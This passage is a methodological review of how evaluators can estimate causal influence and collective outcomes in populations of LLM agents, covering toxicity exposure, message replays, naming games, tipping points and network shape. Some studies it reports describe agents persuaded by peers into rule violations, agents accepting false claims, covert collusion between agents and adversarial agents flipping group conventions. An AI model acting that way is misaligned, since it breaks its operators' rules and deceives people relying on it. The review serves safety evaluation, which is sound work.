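Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, make stronger causal claims about Chirper.ai, another social network for AI agents. They studied about 8 million English posts and comments, and counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent commented on it. The number of toxic posts an agent had commented on predicted with 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic comment. Guessing "yes" for every agent would have been right 61% of the time. They conclude that exposure plays a central role in shaping toxic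 behaviour.

This doesn't follow, because every exposure was also an opportunity to write something toxic. If each comment had a fixed 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent had read, 40% of agents would have written at least one toxic comment after 10 exposures and 92% after 50. The observed probability of having written one also rose with exposure to non-toxic posts. It rose more with toxic posts, but agents prone to toxicity may choose toxic posts to comment on. The agents also ran on ten different models, and the analysis didn't adjust for this.

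Coppolillo and colleagues also report that agents that often answered toxic posts with toxic comments had a smaller share of toxic comments on non-toxic posts, with a correlation of −0.81. This pattern, too, is partly a product of their measures, because an agent that wrote only one toxic comment must score zero on one measure and above zero on the other. Monitoring exposure as a warning sign, as they propose, could still work, since a predictor doesn't have to be a cause, but reducing exposure would help only if exposure influences agents.

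The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Li, Li and Zhou measured the content of an agent's later posts, while the studies of sentiment and toxicity mostly measured immediate replies. An agent replying to a post has that post in its context, so it could match the tone without changing its later posts.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, reports that agents posted more and drifted away from their stated personas after receiving many upvotes. This does not necessarily contradict Li, Li and Zhou, who tested whether agents moved towards the posts that scored well, because agents can drift away from a persona without doing that.

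### Getting closer to a causal estimate

Fixed effects give each agent its own baseline, and can do the same for each model on each day:

Y_it = α_i + δ_mt + βE_it + error

Here E_it is 1 if agent i had received the claim from a contact by day t. The term α_i absorbs anything constant about the agent, such as its operator, and δ_mt absorbs anything that affects all agents on model m that day, such as an update. A similar term for each operator and day would absorb a change that an operator made to all its agents' prompts. In the earlier illustration, this method would estimate β as zero, apart from chance variation. It would fail if some agents on a model got a new assignment that led them both to join a forum and to repeat its rumours.

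The evaluator can also adjust for recorded traits. According to Shalizi and Thomas, the confounding disappears if the records capture everything about an agent that affects its behaviour, or everything that affects its connections. Records of people are rarely that complete. A company that hosts every agent could come much closer by recording each one's model, instructions and memory. Outside researchers usually can't get this information, and Li, Han and colleagues list missing system prompts as a limitation of their study.

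Another check is to compare agents' outcomes from before they made contact. If agents that later connect already repeat the claim at similar rates, contact can't have caused that similarity. This check can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time as the contact, such as a new assignment.

A placebo connection links an agent to another that is as similar to it as its real contacts are but couldn't have influenced it. For example, the evaluator might pair each agent with one that has the same model, operator and forum but whose messages never reached it. If the placebo contact's behaviour predicts the agent's behaviour as well as a real contact's does, the association probably isn't influence. The shuffles in the Moltbook studies are weaker placebos because pairing agents or posts at random removes homophily along with influence, so an association that disappears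 after shuffling could have come from either.

A natural experiment is an event that changes who receives a message for reasons unrelated to how the agents would have behaved. For example, a faulty mail server might delay the false claim for 200 agents, and the evaluator could compare their rates with everyone else's. The comparison works only if the fault affected nothing else that influences those rates. Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown wouldn't qualify, because it affected every agent and left no comparison group.

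When none of these methods is convincing, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. For one hidden yes-or-no trait alone to explain a doubling of the rate, it must be at least twice as common among exposed agents as among unexposed ones, and must at least double the rate among agents that have it. In the sentiment study, replies to negative content were negative 1.7 times as often as replies to neutral content. A gloomy persona could explain all of this if it were at least 1.7 times as common among agents replying to negative content and affected tone strongly enough. That seems quite possible when agents choose what to answer.

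### Replaying an agent without a message

Software agents allow a test that nobody can run on people. If the logs contain everything that was in an agent's context, the evaluator can return the agent to the same position without a neighbour's message:

1. Restore the agent's model, instructions, memory and message history from just before the decision.
2. Run the decision many times and check that the agent usually does what it did in the log.
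3. Remove or replace the message, and run the decision the same number of times.
4. Compare how often the agent repeats the claim in the two sets of runs.

Suppose an agent repeats a claim in 60 of 200 runs with a message and 4 of 200 without it. The message's effect is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 35. Homophily and a shared model can't explain the difference, because both sets of runs use the same agent, prompt and history. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) calls this kind of test a message rerun. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also compares distributions of outcomes, since any single rerun may differ from the log by chance.

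A message can matter even if removing it changes little. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, created conversations in which two or three messages each gave an agent enough reason to break a rule. With two messages, removing the most influential one lowered violations only from 99% to 81%, while removing the set chosen by his method lowered them to 7%. With three, removing one left violations at 99%, while removing the chosen set lowered them to 10%. He therefore measures both how much support for an action is lost when a message is removed and how much the message provides on its own.

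Repetition had a similar effect in a meeting-scheduling task where some agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling. Chidichimo replayed 220 cases in which an agent had believed them. Even with the full conversation, the agents gave the false answer only 58% of the time on replay, so 58% is the baseline for the other figures. Removing the most influential message lowered the rate to 50%. Removing a chosen set of messages, on average about half of the conversation, lowered it to 2%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 41%.

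*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) sets a minimum standard for such replays: the logged action must be the most common one in at least 60% of turns. The choice of replacement message also matters. An early version of the paper's method used messages from other rounds, which referred to the wrong prices and events, so the revised method uses alternatives that the sender might have written in the same situation. Replacing a message measures the effect of its particular content, unlike deleting it, which measures the effect of receiving it at all.

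Traces of a deleted message may remain elsewhere in the history, such as in the agent's own earlier replies. In conversations that agents wrote themselves, Chidichimo found another agent's message among the direct causes of 74% of the violations he analysed. The share rose to 95% when he included messages that had supported the deciding agent's earlier replies. Removing only the direct causes would miss this indirect influence.

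The evaluator should also sample from all cases in which agents received the claim, because replaying only those in which they repeated it would exaggerate how persuasive it usually is.

### Why a replay covers only one step

Chidichimo limits his causal conclusion to the decision he replays. If the agent doesn't repeat the claim, its contacts receive different messages and may act differently, so the rest of the log no longer describes what would have happened. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about repeated games, where changing one action changes the history behind every later decision.

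A rumour with this 28-point effect could therefore die out or spread widely. Suppose each agent that repeats the claim sends it to three agents that haven't heard it. On average, those messages cause 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 more agents to repeat the claim, and the rumour fades. With four new recipients the figure is 1.12, and the rumour can keep growing. This calculation assumes that each recipient hears the claim only once and that nobody corrects it.

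To learn what happens after the change, the evaluator has to continue the run from that point. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that delete or replace an event and then rerun everything after it. For a population, this is an experiment on copies of the whole population, all started from the moment of the change, rather than an analysis of logs.

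## Extrapolating from a test population to a deployed one

A test population usually has fewer agents, fewer models and a simpler network than the deployed one. Any of these differences can change the outcome, even if each agent responds to a given message in the same way. In the earlier example, when each agent told four others, an average of 1.12 of them repeated the rumour, so it could keep growing. If a fifth of the agents ran a model that never repeats the claim, that average would fall to 0.90 and the rumour would fade. In a group of 20, even a growing rumour soon stops spreading because few agents are left that haven't heard it.

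An evaluator who tests only one population can't tell how close that population is to such a turning point. Researchers have mapped some of these points using games simple enough to run thousands of times.

### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to agree on a word without seeing what the whole group is doing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, ran it mostly with groups of 24:

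1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets the rules, the allowed words in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population.
3. Each agent names a word without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, and the program picks another pair.

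The game does not reward agreement across the group, but groups on all four models came to use a single word. When agents had ten letters to choose from, groups on three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as there are agents.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had no initial favourite. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance over 10,000 attempts. Groups of these agents still favoured M. By an agent's third interaction, its chance of choosing M was already 56.3%, averaged over the eight most likely histories.

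Agents leaned towards M because of how they handled mismatches. After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's word. After a second mismatch in which the partner had switched too, the agent had conflicting evidence, and it followed its latest partner 85% of the time if that partner had said M but only 45% of the time if the partner had said Q.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of a benchmark in which the agent chooses one word with no history. But the uneven response to failure is a property of the individual agent, and a one-agent test could detect it by giving the agent different histories. Such a test can't show how often each history arises, because that depends on the other agents.

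### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues used such histories to build a simulation that needs much less computation. With two words, each interaction has four possible results, so a record of up to five interactions can take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. For each form, they stored the probability that the model assigns to each word. These probabilities are the agent's policy. A simulated agent looks up its record and draws a word with the stored probabilities, without calling the model again. According to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, the team simulated groups of between two and a million agents.

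They extracted policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B for 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It amplified some, so that a word which single agents slightly favoured won most runs. It created preferences where single agents had been neutral. It also reversed some, so that the group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. The standard naming-game model, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. The direction also varied by model. Given "her" and "his", single agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups on QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

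Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose with group size:

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

An evaluator who tested three agents would report a mild preference, but a deployment of 1,000 would make the same choice every time. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

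Population size can also change the direction of the result. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay", so a pilot with five agents would have missed the reversal.

### Basins of attraction

A mean-field model explains why large groups become predictable. It ignores individual agents and follows the share of the population in each state, on the assumption that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, use a version with only one share to follow. An agent sees how many others support each of two opinions and then states its own. If m is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the agent chooses the first with probability

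P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. The formula fitted almost all of the tested combinations of nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions.

Suppose the agents in the example population write dates either day first or month first, with β = 2 and a slight bias towards day first, h = 0.1. If half of them write the day first, the next agent to choose does so with probability 60%, so the share rises until it settles at about 99%. If only 30% write the day first, that probability is 23%, and the share falls to about 3.5%. The population moves to the day-first outcome from any starting share above about 40%, and to the month-first outcome from any share below that. These two ranges are the outcomes' basins of attraction.

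If each agent begins by tossing a coin, a group of ten has a 17% chance of starting below the line. The chance is about 2% for a group of 100 and less than one in a billion for a group of 1,000. Small groups can also cross the line by chance later. In a large group, such fluctuations almost cancel out, so the starting point determines the outcome.

Flint and colleagues apply the same idea to all 1,365 forms of an agent's record. If x_k is the share of agents whose record has form k, then

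dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The probability that an agent with record i meets one with record j is x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent's record then has form k. The sum counts agents whose records enter form k, and the −x_k term counts those whose records leave it.

Agreement on a word is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement is stable either on the stronger word only or on each of the two words. When agreement on either word is stable, a large population that starts with no history always ends up with the stronger word, but one that already uses the weaker word would keep it. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so large populations never settle, although small ones do.

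### Tipping points and starting states

Identical populations can end in opposite states when two outcomes are both stable. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on "gender self-identification". When 90% of agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually all runs stayed with it. At starting splits between these two, repeated runs from the same split could settle on either option. An evaluator who tested only even splits would never have seen a group settle on "biological sex classification".

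The starting state doesn't always matter. The same model chose "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" from every start, and Llama 3.1 8B always settled on gender self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues could use β and h alone to predict which populations would get stuck. They checked the prediction with 20 pairs of opinions per model and ten runs for each pair. Every run started with 95% of agents holding the opinion their bias opposed.

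A temporary disturbance can permanently move a population from one basin to another. De Marzo and colleagues expanded the group of 50 Gemma agents with 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after they removed the 35. The added agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, although the paper's abstract attributes the danger to small numbers of adversarial agents. On a similar energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

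In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game experiments, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker word without any committed agents.

None of these thresholds should be applied to a deployed system. Flint and colleagues used models that are now old, ran every agent in a group on the same model, and let any agent meet any other. The agents' only task was matching words. The study's measure of bias also compares groups with single agents, not with human values. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, bias again appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers haven't established whether reversals also occur in that version.

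More agents don't always make agreement more likely, either. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents that could see the whole group's choices stopped coordinating above a certain group size, which depended on the model. An evaluator therefore can't predict even whether adding agents will make agreement more or less likely without knowing what information each agent receives.

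### What network shape changes

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, removed the assumption that any agent can meet any other. They placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents with the same stored policies on four kinds of network. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement, and in 40 of them the same word usually won on every network. Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours.

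The two exceptions show the risk of extrapolating from a single network. When 1,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The reversal grew stronger with size, so it can't be a fluke of small groups.

Network shape can also determine whether a population agrees. Large populations of Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had only four neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree, so agreement depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

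Position mattered most for tipping points. The network with the largest hubs had 10,000 agents. Overturning a word there took a median of about 260 committed agents in the best-connected positions, 1,600 in random positions, and about 3,500 in the least connected positions. A test in which everyone can meet has no hubs, so it can't reveal this weakness. It can also give a wrong estimate of how many randomly placed agents are needed. For Phi-4's stronger words, the median share of committed agents needed was 29% when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had four neighbours, while for Llama it rose from 24% to 31%.

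Other studies differ on how much network shape matters. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied the level of sorting, meaning how strongly agents were linked to others with the same initial opinion. When most links crossed between the two camps, agents on a small Llama model soon moved towards agreeing that it was the same ship. When links were almost entirely inside each camp, opinions stayed fragmented. Agents on a small Gemma model hardly moved on any network unless the prompt included their neighbours' opinions, in which case network shape mattered for them too. Each configuration was run ten times, but always on the same network for a given level of sorting, so the results can't fully separate the effect of sorting from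 the peculiarities of the five networks.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has the same weakness on a larger scale. The experiment covered four models, five networks of 18 to 42 agents and 55 policy statements, in 4,400 runs. With one persuader, between 22% and 52% of agents in the densest network moved towards its position, depending on the model, compared with 69–83% in the sparser ones. With two opposing persuaders, more agents moved towards the first persuader in the dense network than in the sparser ones. The paper attributes these differences to density, but all 880 runs on a dense network used the same one, so they don't show whether other dense networks would behave the same way. The agents' starting beliefs also depended on their positions in that network.

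The main evidence that network structure matters little comes from *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports 2,560 simulations (the team's July abstract gives 1,280) in which groups of 48 agents judged medical statements after seeing a summary of their neighbours' views. The outcome was the change in the share of agents holding the most common view. Replacing a uniform population with a mix of general and specialist models had a large effect on this change (1.41 standard deviations). Within the mixed populations, the type of network made little difference, with the share rising by 19 percentage points on one type and 17 on the other.

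That is good evidence that the mix of models matters, although all 15 models belonged to the Llama 3 family. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because both network types were random designs without large hubs or groups sorted by opinion, the features that mattered in the other studies. The uniform populations also started at or near full agreement, so the choice of network could have little effect on them.

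An agent's response may even depend on how many contacts it has. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model how many of their contacts had shared a political post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, an agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An exposure mapping based only on the fraction of contacts who shared the post would treat the two cases as the same.

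### Sweeping size, mix and network

Since no single test population is a safe guide, an evaluator should test a range of them. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author of the group-size study, told Quadir: "you have to sweep the range". For the example population, that could mean:

1. **Size:** Run groups of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 agents, and keep resources such as queue capacity in the same proportion to agents as in deployment.
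2. **Mix:** At each size, vary the share of agents on each model or version.
3. **Network:** Compare networks with the same average number of contacts but different hubs and clusters, and generate several networks of each kind.
4. **Starting state:** Begin some runs with almost nobody repeating the false claim, some with half the agents doing so and some with nearly all.
5. **Jumps:** Where neighbouring settings give very different results, test the settings between them. Passaro and colleagues kept halving the gap until they had located each tipping point to within one percentage point.

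The evaluator should plot every run, because averages can hide a tipping point. If half the runs end with 3% of agents repeating a claim and half with 99%, the average of 51% describes none of them. Raising a setting step by step within one run and then lowering it also helps. If the population switches at a different point on the way down, its state depends on its history.

Six population sizes, five agent mixes, four networks and three starting states make 360 settings, or 7,200 runs if each is repeated 20 times. Few evaluators could afford that with real agents, so most of the runs need a surrogate, a model that imitates the agents' choices and costs less to run. The stored policies of Flint and colleagues are one example. An earlier version of their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), checked these policies against 1,000 real answers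 from Phi-4 for each of 64 possible records. The policies differed significantly from the answers for four records, about as many as expected by chance. That check used one pair of words and a memory of three interactions. The method soon becomes impractical with a longer memory, because a record of up to ten interactions has about 1.4 million possible forms.

Matching single answers isn't enough, because small errors can accumulate as agents respond to one another. The evaluator should also run real agents at a few settings, including some close to a predicted jump. Baumann and Starnini did this with networks of 1,000 agents. They first measured how likely an agent was to share a post for each number of contacts and each number that had shared it, which took about two million queries per post. An agent gets another chance to share whenever one more contact does, so if f(j) is its chance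 of sharing when j contacts have done so, its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − [1 − f(1)][1 − f(2)] … [1 − f(m)]

Predictions built on these measurements closely matched the full simulations, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. A surrogate that gave every agent the same averaged response did much worse. On the network with hubs, it predicted that posts would take off from almost no initial sharers, whereas in the full simulations about 6% to 15% of agents had to share a post initially for it to take off. Baumann and Starnini note that the good match was to be expected because their agents had no memory and saw only a count. Predicting the behaviour of agents that remember conversations would be a harder test of a surrogate.

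A surrogate can also be accurate for one outcome and poor for another. Savcisens and colleagues could reproduce the overall level of agreement from each agent's current belief and the population's current split of opinion. In mixed populations, knowing which model each agent ran on helped them predict which individual agents would change their minds.

Finally, the evaluator should write down, before deployment, at least one prediction that a rival explanation contradicts, and then compare it with what happens. Suppose the surrogate predicts that the queue will collapse when 60% of agents have the new version, while a simpler model predicts a steady decline. If both predict 8.8 jobs per agent at 40%, observing 8.8 favours neither. Upgrading 65% of the agents in one office with its own queue would distinguish between them while limiting the damage, provided that the collapse also happens in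 a group that small.

### One deployed population, one history

Deployment data can't replace the sweep, because a deployed population has only one history. A year of daily records on 1,000 deployed agents describes one population, so it provides only one observation of any network-level measure. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) likewise counts each simulated society of 100 agents as a single observation of such measures.

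Suppose a population has a 1% chance of a collective failure each month. It has an 89% chance of going a year without one, and an operator would need to watch it for about 25 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After a year without failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the monthly risk is still 22%. These calculations assume that months are independent, and the observation period must start again after any upgrade that changes the agents' behaviour.

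If the population can settle into one of several stable states, its months of operation aren't independent samples, and the record is even less informative. GPT-4o groups of 100 agents settled on the weaker of two words in 1.9% of runs. A deployed group of this kind would settle only once, with a 98% chance of choosing the stronger word. Years of further data would then show agents repeating that word, with no sign that the group could have chosen the other.

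Data from separate deployments can be combined. If 50 companies each ran such a population for a year without a collective failure, the 600 months of data would lower the upper limit on the monthly risk from 22% to 0.5%, as long as the populations' failures were independent. If all 50 used the same model, their failures would not be independent, and the limit would be higher.
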